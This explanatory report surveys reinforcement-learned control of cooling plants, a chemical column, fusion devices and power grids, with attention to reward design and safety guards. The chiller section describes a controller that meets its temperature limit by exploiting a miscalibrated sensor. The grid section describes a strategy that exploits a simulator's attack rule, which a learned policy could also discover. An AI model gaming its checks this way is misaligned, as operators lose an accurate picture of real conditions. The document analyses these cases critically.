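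The software had to satisfy 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the first group by masking forbidden settings, but it had to predict the readings. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the software added their spread (one standard deviation) to their average as a safety margin. If the limit for the water was 45°F and the networks predicted an average of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.7°F for a given setting, the software would reject that setting because the total of 45.2°F exceeded the limit.

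This controller retrained every day, and for 5 per cent of its decisions it tried promising settings whose effects were uncertain. It needed to explore because the existing rules had used the same settings so often that there was little data on what others would do. Early models predicted the plant's behaviour well on past data without using the settings at all, so a standard accuracy score would not have revealed the flaw. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the direction that engineers expected.

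The controller and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover, then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The controller used 9 per cent less energy than the rules at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building. It kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did.

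This is a much better test than a comparison with last year's energy bill, and engineers had already tuned Trane's rules before it began. The result is less certain as a forecast because the team improved the software during the trials, so the savings didn't come from a single version of the controller. Both trials also took place between seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines ran close to their maximum and there was little left to optimise, so a full summer would probably have lowered the average.

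The controller also learned to work around a badly calibrated sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and in this case it was. However, the limit applied to the main thermometer's reading, not the water's actual temperature. If the main thermometer had read 2°F low instead, the building would have received water at 47°F with no sign of a violation.

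### Saving electricity at the expense of something else

Suppose a data hall gives off 900 kilowatts of heat and has two chillers, each able to remove 1,000. Running both takes 20 kilowatts more electricity than running one, so a reward based only on electricity favours running only one.

If that chiller trips, the other needs ten minutes to start and cool the water. The servers release 540 megajoules of heat in that time. If the hall and the water in its pipes warm by one degree Celsius for every 45 megajoules, the temperature rises by 12 degrees. If both chillers were already running, the other could take over the whole load at once.

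The table shows the hourly cost of this loss of reserve and of two other ways of saving electricity. All the figures are invented and assume that electricity costs $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. Each row includes only the loss listed in it.

| Way of saving electricity | Saved per hour | What it uses up | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one chiller instead of two | 20 kWh ($2.40) | Cooling reserve | $10.00 |
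| Stop a chiller between hourly peaks | 10 kWh ($1.20) | One extra start | $3.00 |
| Spray water on the outdoor coils | 25 kWh ($3.00) | 1 cubic metre of water | $4.00 |

Running without reserve cooling costs an average of $10 an hour if a chiller trips once every 5,000 hours and the overheated hall costs $50,000. Each chiller start causes $3 of wear if parts worth $60,000 last for 20,000 starts. A controller that minimises only electricity use ignores these costs, so it will choose savings that lose money overall.

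Designers can add the missing cost to the reward as a penalty, but the penalty has to be large enough. A penalty of $2 an hour for running without reserve changes nothing, because running one chiller still saves $2.40, but a penalty of $3 makes the controller run both. The right penalty depends on how often chillers fail, which the controller is unlikely to learn from experience. Running on alternate days for three months gives it about 1,100 hours of data, with about a one in five chance of even one trip.

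Instead of assigning a value to spare cooling capacity, the designers could set a constraint that if one chiller stops, the others already running must be able to carry the full load. In the example, this rules out running a single chiller, however much electricity it would save. The rule would also have to apply when a data centre reduces its cooling because the electricity grid is short of power, since that would use up the same spare capacity.

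To limit wear, Luo and colleagues allowed each chiller to switch on or off no more than once every two hours. Their networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to tell whether a chiller would be needed again soon, so the team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

Saving energy does not always reduce reserve capacity. In data from one plant, running two chillers used more electricity than running one at a light load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of cooling), but less at 800 tons. Google's operators also learned from their software to spread the load over more equipment. Saving energy and keeping reserve capacity tend to conflict at light loads, when running a second machine looks wasteful.

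The controller's constraints also sometimes conflicted during the trials, leaving it no permitted setting, because building managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly. The plant then went back to Trane's rules. It also did so automatically if the controller broke a limit by too much, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the controller resume.

### Later installations and who measured them

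Meta began a pilot of reinforcement-learned cooling control at one of its data-centre regions in 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that sets only how much air the fans supply. Meta trained it in a physics simulator, starting from real records, and reports that it used 20 per cent less fan energy and 4 per cent less water while keeping the temperature within specification. In September 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres. All of this information comes from Meta.

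Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*) trained a policy for a commercial data centre in China entirely on past operating records, without a simulator or experiments on the live system. During 2024 the policy ran the air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours. The operator first let it control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them.

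The policy sets each unit's fan speed and the opening of its cold-water valve. Its reward is

reward = constant − β₁ × Σ (fan speed)³ − β₂ × Σ ln(1 + e^(T − limit)) − β₃ × Σ (valve opening) − β₄ × (a similar penalty for warm air leaving the units)

where T is the temperature at each sensor in the aisles that supply cool air to the servers. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10 per cent saves about 27 per cent of its power. The temperature penalty for one sensor, before weighting, is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. It therefore starts to discourage heat before the limit, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh it. The designers choose the β weights to prevent that.

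Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent with no temperature violations. Two rival RL methods saved energy on a small test rig with 22 servers but let the air get too warm, even though they were trained on the right quantities.

The savings figure covers only the air-cooling units. These used about 4 to 6 per cent as much electricity as the servers, so a 20 per cent cut saves roughly 1 kilowatt for every 100 used by the servers. The policy saved electricity mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider, which can shift some of the cooling work to pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. The researchers expect this effect to be small, but they didn't measure it. The largest savings come from comparing autumn runs with two days of conventional control in May. The policy also did better in a separate, fairer comparison of two consecutive fortnights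 in summer.

| Source | Reported saving | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | About 30% of cooling energy | Past performance | The company |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days | The developers |
| Meta | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | The existing control system | The company |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% of air-unit energy | Conventional control on other days | The developers |

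These percentages refer to different parts of the cooling system, so they can't be used to rank the controllers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) gives a similar warning about the published results it collects, which mix simulations with field tests and include a 45 per cent cost reduction.

Measuring too small an area can exaggerate savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building in which an advanced controller ran the heating in one quarter of the floor area. Over five cold days, heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, a saving of 18 per cent. But the cooler rooms drew heat from their neighbours, which cost $1.21 more to heat, so the building as a whole saved $0.62, or 1.5 per cent.

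When energy prices change slowly, the error follows a simple formula:

overestimate ÷ true saving = (heat flow to neighbouring rooms per degree) ÷ (heat flow outdoors per degree)

In the example, the inner walls let through twice as much heat per degree as the outer ones, so the apparent saving is three times the true one. A room with no outside walls has no true saving. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of a building, and none of those corrected for this heat flow. The controllers in these papers include model predictive control as well as RL. The same error occurred in the merge experiment, which measured speeds only near the merge and so missed delays elsewhere.

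Independent tests of commercial products are beginning. Focus on Energy's *AI-Enabled HVAC Controls Field Study*, which runs in Wisconsin from June to December 2026, covers Trane's BrainBox AI and a rival product. Its description doesn't say whether either uses RL. The work in *LC-Opt* (2025) on RL for liquid cooling in newer supercomputers has not yet reached production equipment. The plan is to move from a simulator to a small physical rig, then to an open-loop test in a real data centre.

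### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. The one with the lower boiling point evaporates more easily and rises, while the other collects at the bottom. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a learned controller ran part of a column at a chemical plant owned by the Japanese company JSR. The industrial-automation company Yokogawa developed the controller with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The companies themselves reported the results that follow.

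The column separated two substances with similar boiling points, using waste heat to save energy. Operators had adjusted its valves by hand because conventional controllers handled sudden weather changes poorly. Yokogawa (2022) says the new controller operated valves to keep the liquid at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible. The controller ran for 35 days (840 hours), and the product met the standard for shipment. The announcement does not identify the valves or give a figure for energy.

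The companies trained the controller in a simulator they had built from the plant's design data. They then checked its responses to past operating data, including records of faults. Next they checked its responses to live data, and experienced operators judged whether its instructions were satisfactory. The controller took control of the column only after these checks, through the plant's existing control system and with the existing safety interlocks in place.

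In March 2023 the plant adopted the controller permanently, after nearly a year of trials. By then JSR had sold the business that owned the plant, and that business had become ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reports that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, this figure covers only the steam that had been used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total emissions fell by a smaller percentage. Yokogawa also reports that the controller ran stably through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 degrees and still worked after maintenance had altered the plant.

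A year of continuous production is strong evidence of reliability by the standards of this field. The size of the saving is harder to judge, because the companies don't explain in their announcements how they allowed for weather or production levels when comparing the controller with manual operation. They also don't describe the reward function, although Takamitsu Matsubara, the professor who helped develop the algorithm, called reward design the key to RL.

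The companies had planned responses to a malfunction of the AI, but they don't describe how an operator would take over. Manual control is the obvious fallback, since people ran these valves before, but it may become less reliable over time. Experienced staff were retiring, which was one reason for installing the controller, and the remaining staff no longer practise the task every day.

### Shutdown systems and the failures they miss

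If the operators and the controller both fail, a process plant usually has another defence, a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic unit and means of stopping the process. Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through* explains that the SIS brings the plant to a safe state when the ordinary control system has failed. In a column, it might close the steam valve if the pressure passed a fixed limit, whichever controller had caused the rise.

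The safety instrumented system (SIS) works only if it is independent of the control system. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns of failures that disable several layers of protection at once. It recommends physical separation and different technologies, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure without electronics.

Engineers rate many safety instrumented systems (SISs) by their probability of failing when needed. Suppose an SIS fails once in 100 demands and the plant needs it once every ten years. A dangerous failure should then happen about once in 1,000 years. If a new policy saves steam by running closer to the pressure limit and triggers the SIS once a year, the interval drops to 100 years, even though the SIS itself hasn't changed. A plant that installs a learned controller should therefore compare shutdowns and near-shutdowns before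 and after, as well as steam use.

An SIS can also fail without anyone noticing, because its valve may sit unused for years. HSE's *Functional safety* lists standards and guidance for the process industry, including a guide to proof testing, in which staff periodically check that the system still works.

Even a perfect safety instrumented system (SIS) responds only to the measurements its designers gave it. A policy with the wrong purity target can produce unusable chemicals all day at a safe pressure. A policy that adjusts a valve every minute moves it about 526,000 times a year, 30 times as often as an operator who adjusts it every half hour. No single movement is dangerous, but together they wear the valve, and the SIS would not respond until the valve leaks or sticks. It would not detect the loss of cooling reserve in the data hall either, since temperatures stay normal until the chiller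 trips.

A good controller can make slow deterioration harder to see. Dirt and mineral deposits reduce a chiller's performance over months or years. If the controller compensates by running the pumps or cooling towers harder, the water stays at its target temperature and operators see nothing wrong. To detect the deterioration, they need separate records, such as the energy used per unit of cooling, the number of valve movements and, in chemical plants, laboratory tests of the product.

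### Ten thousand commands a second

If the plasma in a tokamak's ring-shaped chamber drifts or changes shape, it can touch the wall and collapse. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. If a displacement of 1 millimetre doubled every millisecond, it would reach about 13 centimetres after seven milliseconds.

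In the 2022 Nature paper *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a learned controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The controller read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It would issue 2,200 sets of commands in the 220 milliseconds an expert drone pilot takes to react.

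The researchers trained the policy in a simulator of the plasma's magnetic behaviour. The reward measured how closely the plasma followed a chosen position, shape and current. They ended a training run if the policy broke one of the machine's operating limits, and they discouraged it from entering conditions where the simulator was known to be unreliable. In the real experiments, TCV's conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the policy. The policy produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

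These results show fast and precise control, but a TCV experiment lasts only about two seconds, which is too short to show the effects of slow wear or seasonal changes like those the Japanese column went through in a year.

Tokamaks also have protection systems, separate from the plasma controller, that monitor quantities such as the coil currents and end the experiment if one passes its limit. As with a walking robot, stopping can cause damage. A sudden collapse of the plasma, called a disruption, can send intense heat and magnetic forces into the surrounding structure. TCV is small enough to withstand this, but a power-station tokamak would contain far more energy. A plasma changes too fast for an operator to try another setting and wait an hour, as they could if a chiller's water were getting warmer, so engineers have to decide on every response beforehand and build it into the controller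 or the protection system.

Later work has improved accuracy and addressed other instabilities. In 2024, Brendan Tracey and colleagues reported controlling the plasma's shape up to 65 per cent more accurately in simulation, and training at least three times faster. They confirmed the improvements in experiments on TCV. The 2025 paper on DIII-D, an American tokamak, describes a policy trained in a simulator that covers the plasma's heat and pressure as well as its magnetic field. The policy works directly from magnetic sensor signals, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape.

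Two 2026 papers cover reinforcement learning for control of EXL-50U, a Chinese spherical tokamak. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* deals with the plasma's height, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* deals with the arrangement of the magnetic field. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses the sim-to-real gap with controllers meant to tolerate errors in the model used to train them.

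Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues used RL on DIII-D to avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic field that confines the plasma. The reward in their 2024 Nature paper makes the trade-off between output and safety explicit. When the predicted risk of tearing is below a chosen threshold, the reward increases with plasma pressure, which fusion needs. Above the threshold, the reward no longer depends on pressure and falls as the risk rises. The researchers still have to choose the threshold, and a higher one allows more pressure at a greater risk of losing the plasma.

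## Electricity networks

Operators can shut down a chemical plant or end a fusion experiment to protect the equipment, but on an electricity network a shutdown is the accident they are trying to prevent. Researchers have tested learned controllers on simulated networks for many years, but most new tools in control rooms either advise staff or are not known to use RL.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

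Frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. The large generators on the European network turn in step, producing current at 50 cycles a second. When consumption exceeds generation, they slow down and the frequency falls.

Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at each point, must also stay within limits, because equipment disconnects itself when voltage is too high or too low. In April 2025, high voltage in Spain made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and blacked out Spain and Portugal.

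Line loading is the current in a line as a share of the most it can safely carry. Current heats the metal, and a hot line stretches and sags towards the ground. Automatic switches called relays disconnect a line that stays overloaded.

An operator can't send electricity down a chosen line, because it divides among all the available paths. When one line disconnects, the others pick up its flow at once:

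flow on line A after B fails = (flow on A before) + (share of B's flow that moves to A) × (flow on B before)

Relays protect power lines from damage by disconnecting them, but the rest of the network then has more power to carry. If this overloads another line, its relay disconnects it too, and the overload spreads. In August 2003, lines in Ohio sagged into trees and tripped, and the resulting cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

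### Two parallel lines and the single-failure rule

Operators guard against cascading failures with the N-1 rule. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* defines this as the requirement that the grid remain stable if any single element fails.

Suppose a city needs 190 megawatts (MW) and two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, connect it to a distant power station. Power from the station costs $30 per megawatt-hour, and power from a plant inside the city costs $70. These figures are invented.

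| Plan | Flow on each line | Local plant | Cost per hour | Flow on the remaining line if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 95 MW | 0 MW | $5,700 | 190 MW |
| Single-failure rule | 50 MW | 90 MW | $9,300 | 100 MW |
| Single-failure rule with fast response | 60 MW | 70 MW | $8,500 | 120 MW, then 100 MW |

A policy rewarded for low operating cost chooses the first plan. Both lines are within their limits, so a guard that checks only present loading would allow the plan. When one line fails, the other has to carry almost twice its limit. If the remaining line's relay trips before anyone can start the local plant, the whole city loses power.

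Adding a penalty for blackouts may not change the choice. If one of the two lines fails about once a year, the cheap plan saves $3,600 an hour for an average of 8,760 hours between failures, so the penalty would have to exceed $31.5 million to outweigh the savings. A three-hour blackout costs only $5.7 million if each megawatt-hour not supplied is valued at $10,000. That estimate leaves out the chance of the failure spreading beyond the city.

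The single-failure rule forbids the cheap plan, however much it would save. The third plan is allowed only if a line can carry 120 MW for a short time and the local plant can reliably add 20 MW before that time runs out. Fast control can therefore save money, but the city's supply then depends on the control working.

Checking the rule on a real network takes a lot of computing. *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026), by the French software company Artelys, describes a model of the central European network with 120,000 nodes. The security analysis covers 10,000 possible failures and 24 points in time, and has to finish in five minutes.

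### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE, which operates France's high-voltage network, and its partners have run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Teams submit a controller, and the organisers test it on simulated weeks that are new to it. The first edition, in 2019, used a network with only 20 lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder edition held in late 2020, which attracted more than 300 participants.

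The simulator, Grid2Op, calculates the flow on every line at five-minute intervals. It does not model frequency changes over seconds, so the competitions mainly test how well controllers manage line loading.

A controller can take two main kinds of action:

- Switching connects or disconnects a line, or rearranges the connections inside a substation so that electricity takes different paths. It costs very little.
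- Redispatch changes how much each power station generates. It costs more because expensive plants replace cheaper ones.

The number of switching options is very large. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives a theoretical upper limit of 2⁵³² arrangements for a later competition network with 118 substations.

In 2020, a run ended as soon as any customer lost supply. The score for each week was −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week. Lower operating costs could add up to 20 more points, but no team earned them.

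Teams could choose their own training reward. The winner, a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, rewarded its controller for lasting longer. A week spent close to the limits therefore earned the same reward as a week with plenty of spare capacity, provided that both avoided a blackout. In one of the two contests, the organisers' software attacked heavily loaded lines at random times, which gave controllers a reason to keep some capacity in reserve.

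Baidu's team cut the possible actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them. They then improved the network with an evolutionary method, which tries variations of the network and keeps those that score best. The evolutionary step added about 10 points. Like the other leading RL entries, the controller also simulated its best options before acting.

RL's advantage over ordinary software was sometimes small. In the contest with changing amounts of renewable energy, Baidu scored 51.06. The runner-up, which did not use RL, scored 49.32 by running simulations over an ordered list of 200 switching actions.

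### How often the winners blacked out

Each contest had 24 test weeks. Baidu's controller won both, but no entry completed 9 of the weeks in one contest or 7 in the other, so Baidu's controller failed in at least that many.

| Contest | Baidu's score | Weeks no entry completed | Organisers' later assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on lines | 59.26 | 9 of 24 | 7 looked solvable, 2 nearly impossible |
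| Changing renewable share | 51.06 | 7 of 24 | 4 looked solvable, 3 infeasible |

The organisers chose difficult weeks, and the attacks were far more frequent than ordinary line failures, so these results are not forecasts for a real network. But most of the failed weeks appeared to have a solution.

In one simulated December week, an attack disconnected a major line at 6 a.m. Over the next four hours, Baidu's controller took 20 actions, some in combinations too complicated for human operators to study easily, and kept the network running when every other entry failed. The network then blacked out after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a human could probably have handled. They concluded that such software would be better as an assistant than as a fully autonomous operator.

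Controllers also performed badly under disturbances of a kind missing from their training. An earlier Baidu entry scored 58.21 on a network without attacks and 19.10 once attacks began. The version trained with attacks scored 71.21 and 61.05 in the same two tests.

### The 2026 competition

The newest results come from a 2026 edition run with AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power, rail and air-traffic networks. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries. The entry completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test, and the other 9 per cent or so ended early. The network had 186 lines. Under the rules, a line disconnected after more than three consecutive overloaded time steps, or immediately if it carried more than twice its limit.

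This controller uses approximate calculations to pick promising actions, simulates each one 10 minutes ahead, and chooses the one with the lowest combined cost of overloads, wasted renewable energy and redispatch. It has no learned decision rule. Several versions were also run on 764 practice weeks.

| Controller | Weeks completed out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without deliberately keeping certain lines off | 679 |
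| Without one of its two generation optimisers | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| That same optimiser alone | 70 |

The optimiser helped as part of the full controller but did worse than taking no action when used alone. In that case it usually failed because it proposed changes in generation that the power stations couldn't make. The full controller simulated each proposal before acting and could reject it.

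Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learned parts at three points. A neural network that proposed actions gave no detectable improvement, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training. These results cover only the models they tried, but they do show that an RL entry in these competitions needs to beat a strong conventional controller, not just one that does nothing.

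The controller also took advantage of a simulator rule under which the software that attacked lines cancelled an attack if any line on its target list for that region was already off. The researchers therefore kept one such line switched off in each of the three regions whenever loading allowed. Without this measure, attacks across the practice weeks rose from 62 to 2,378.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose that the strategy works by keeping a line disconnected, because the simulated attacker does not attack a region where a line is already off. They warn that a different attacker could exploit the lost spare capacity, and a storm could still hit the region. People designed this strategy, but the simulator would also reward a learned policy for finding it. Controllers that reconnected lines, normally a sensible repair, completed fewer weeks than those that did nothing, partly because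 reconnecting exposed the region to attack again.

*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) provides a test in which several learned controllers share a network, as separate operators do in practice. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests a method based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, on a network of only 14 substations. Success at that size is weak evidence that the method would work on a network with 120,000 nodes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) warns that researchers often tailor their methods to a particular competition.

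### Many devices responding to one price

Learned controllers could also strain a network from the customers' side. Suppose a company installs the same policy in 200 home car chargers. The policy's reward is minus the cost of electricity, with a large penalty if the car isn't ready by morning. In training, the policy controlled one house, and its choices had no effect on the price or the local cables.

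In an invented neighbourhood, 200 policies each control a charger that draws 7 kilowatts (kW) for two hours. The electricity price falls at midnight every night, and all the policies receive the same signal and start their chargers. The local transformer can carry 1,000 kW. Besides the charging, the homes use 350 kW in the evening or 150 kW at night.

| When charging starts | Chargers running at the peak | Total load |
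|---|---|---|
| On arrival, spread evenly from 5 to 10 p.m. | About 80 | 910 kW |
| At midnight | 200 | 1,550 kW |
| After a random delay of up to 10 minutes from midnight | 200 | 1,550 kW |
| Spread evenly from midnight to 5 a.m. | About 80 | 710 kW |

The charging policy lowers every customer's bill but overloads the transformer. If the electricity company raises the midnight price, all the chargers will move to the next cheapest hour, and the peak will move too. Batteries can cause a larger jump in demand than chargers of the same power, because they can switch from supplying electricity to drawing it.

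A jump in demand can also disturb the grid's frequency. Continental Europe keeps about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses of generation, and about 430,000 of these chargers starting together would use all of it. British rules require new home chargers to include a random delay, normally up to 10 minutes. The delay makes the jump more gradual, but as the table shows, it doesn't protect a local transformer when each car charges for two hours. Protecting the transformer requires spreading start times over several hours or limiting the neighbourhood's total load.

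No well-documented case shows learned controllers causing such a peak, but ordinary automation has created a similar danger. German rules once required solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 cycles a second. As solar power grew, one disturbance could have disconnected more generation than Europe's reserve could replace. From 2012, Germany had owners modify about 300,000 installations so that they would not all switch off at once.

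Learned policies could be harder to check than a written threshold, because nobody may know in advance which price will trigger them. Training many devices together, with a penalty for their combined peak, addresses the cause. Operators can also intervene. Alliander (2026), a Dutch company that runs local networks, describes using prices to move demand, then paying for changes through congestion markets, and finally cutting demand in real time if necessary. RWTH Aachen's *Paper on AI in low-voltage grids accepted at SEST 2026* (2026) announces a study with the energy company E.ON on how well an RL controller for congestion in local networks copes with uncertainty.

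### What network operators run today

Networks already depend heavily on automation that involves no learning. Power stations adjust their output when the frequency changes, and relays disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second. The newer tools mostly help staff with decisions that take minutes or hours.

TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage operator, uses a program called GridOptions to suggest switching plans. The program uses optimisation instead of RL. According to *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, it runs on the evening before and covers nine substations. It calculates the flows for every relevant arrangement, both normally and after a single failure, and selects 20 to 30 plans for closer checking. Operators choose among them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that simple plans of this kind could reduce line congestion by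 10 to 20 per cent.

Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, has gone further with its Optimizer, which Steiner describes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The Optimizer forecasts imbalances between generation and consumption and activates the cheapest reserve power to correct them. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned it from an advisory tool into an automatic system that staff supervise. Steiner, who works for Swissgrid, doesn't say whether it uses RL or give figures for savings and mistakes.

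RL has been used in at least one control centre. In a 2020 paper, Ruisheng Diao, Di Shi and colleagues described a prototype for controlling voltage and reducing energy losses in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. The prototype exchanged data with the control centre's software every five minutes. They tested it on snapshots of the real network, which is weaker evidence than a long trial in which equipment carries out the commands.

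| Tool | Known to use RL? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, Netherlands | No | Suggests switching plans; staff decide |
| Optimizer, Switzerland | Not stated | Activates reserve power automatically |
| Jiangsu prototype, China | Yes | Calculated voltage settings; tested on real network data |
| AI4REALNET assistant, European project | Yes | Research; suggests actions to staff |

Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes the AI4REALNET assistant as a set of RL agents and warning tools that make suggestions while people remain accountable. As of February 2026, the project planned to combine these parts on a computer at RTE in April.

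Britain's system operator, NESO, reached a similar conclusion about switching software in general. Its *Network Topology Optimisation* finds that such tools are still in test environments or provide limited support in control rooms, but expects them to become an essential source of advice for staff in their daily work.

### Why operators are cautious

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, who include staff from TenneT and RTE, say automation should increase in steps, and only after a tool has proved to be reliable and to give suggestions that operators can understand. They also warn that people may trust a tool too much or lose the skills they need to take over. GridOptions still does not measure how uncertain its recommendations are.

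Practical problems also slow adoption. Artelys, which entered the 2023 competition and helped build GridOptions, says data is the main obstacle to bringing learned controllers into control rooms. Developers need realistic records for training and testing, and the finished controller needs a reliable supply of live data. NESO also cites poor user interfaces and difficulty connecting new tools to existing systems. Staff may resist new tools too. Swissgrid's operators hardly used the Optimizer at first, partly because it took too much time, and the company brought in interns to help run it.

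Advocates of more automation argue that human operators will not be able to keep up, because solar and wind output can change quickly and operators already have to combine information from many screens. Better switching could also save money during the roughly ten years it takes to build new lines. Artelys estimates that congestion costs more than $6 billion a year in the United States and that it cost €4.25 billion in Germany in 2022.

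The argument for automation is stronger than the argument for RL in particular. Bessa says that traditional tools can be too slow for real-time switching. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, agree that searching every arrangement is impractical and propose choosing a small set of useful ones in advance. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller also searches a limited set, and made 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, with five minutes allowed for each. A real network is far larger, but conventional software is improving too. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT's new analysis platform runs standard security checks at least ten times as fast as before.

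## Which sectors are most exposed

Walking robots can be called the most exposed sector because they use learned control most widely, electricity networks because one failure could do the most damage, and traffic signals because harm could go unmeasured the longest. The table compares these sectors and includes insulin pumps because Pan and colleagues simulated one.

| Sector | Time from bad command to harm | Reversible? | People one failure could affect | Cost missing from the reward | Guard independent of the policy | Copies of one policy | Field evidence |
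|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Seconds (crash) or minutes (delay) | Crash no, delay partly | People nearby, or a whole queue | Time lost by drivers waiting to join | Driver and factory cruise control | 97 in one test | Five-day road test |
| Traffic signals | Minutes | Mostly | Thousands a day | Pedestrian waits, near-crashes | Conflict monitor, for crashes only | Up to ten intersections | Six weeks against manual control |
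| Speed-limit signs | Seconds to minutes | Crash no | Drivers on 17 miles of road | Crashes | Partial; one guard shares the radar | 67 signs | Long live use, disputed benefit |
| Drones | Under a second | No | People below | Harm to people | Often only a human with a switch | Few so far | Dozens of races; 39-day balloon test |
| Humanoid robots | About a second | No | People within reach | Contact with people | Partial; a power cut causes a fall | Potentially every robot sold | Little for humanoids, more for Spot |
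| Cooling and chemical plants | Minutes to months | Usually | Staff, neighbours, data-centre users | Spare capacity, wear | Local controls, shutdown system | Few | Alternate-day trials; a year of production |
| Fusion devices | Milliseconds | Experiment yes, damage not always | Few | Slow wear | Protection system | One per machine | Repeated short experiments |
| Electricity networks | Seconds to minutes | Supply yes, losses no | Millions | Reserve for the next failure | Relays, which protect lines | Few in control rooms, perhaps many in homes | Simulations and recorded data |
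| Insulin pumps | Tens of minutes to hours | Usually, if someone notices | One patient per pump | Price of insulin | Dose limits and alarms | Potentially every user | One small hospital trial |

A single risk score would need weights to compare an hour's traffic delay with a fractured skull. People who design reward functions also have to choose such weights.

### How to read the table

The time column matters mainly relative to how fast a person can react. A racing drone can hit someone before a supervisor reacts, whereas an operator in a data hall may have ten minutes to respond after a chiller stops. Slow harm isn't always easier to prevent, though. A valve may take a year to wear out, but staff will act in time only if someone counts its movements.

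"Reversible" means a corrected command can restore the previous situation. Colder water brings a warm building back within its temperature limits, and a new green light ends a wait, although nobody gets the lost time back. A corrected command can't undo a collision or a fall.

The number of people a controller's failure could affect depends on what the controller is connected to. A humanoid robot can hurt only the people close to it. The ten intersections in China confirmed to use a learned controller serve 55,000 drivers a day. The 2003 blackout in North America, which had nothing to do with RL, shows how far a failure can spread across a network.

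Most of the examples of risks left out of a reward are taken from published reward functions. Baidu's winning entry in the power-network competition, for example, earned the same reward for running the network near its limits for a week as for running it with capacity to spare. The loss of spare cooling is a hypothetical example, since there were no reports of such an accident in the cooling trials.

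A guard is independent if it still works when both the policy and its sensors are wrong. Traffic signals and process plants have the most independent guards because engineers built them decades before anyone used RL. Drones and humanoids have the least independent guards because they have no state that is safe without active control. Relays on electricity lines are independent, but they can spread a blackout.

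Copies of the same policy can fail together. Suppose 1,000 controllers each make a serious mistake on one day in 100. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 10 controllers fail on a typical day. If all of them share a policy and a trigger, such as the midnight price in the car-charger example, all 1,000 fail on the same day, once in 100 days. The average number of failures is the same, but a network that can absorb 10 at a time may not withstand 1,000. A shared policy also makes repairs easier, since one correction fixes every copy.

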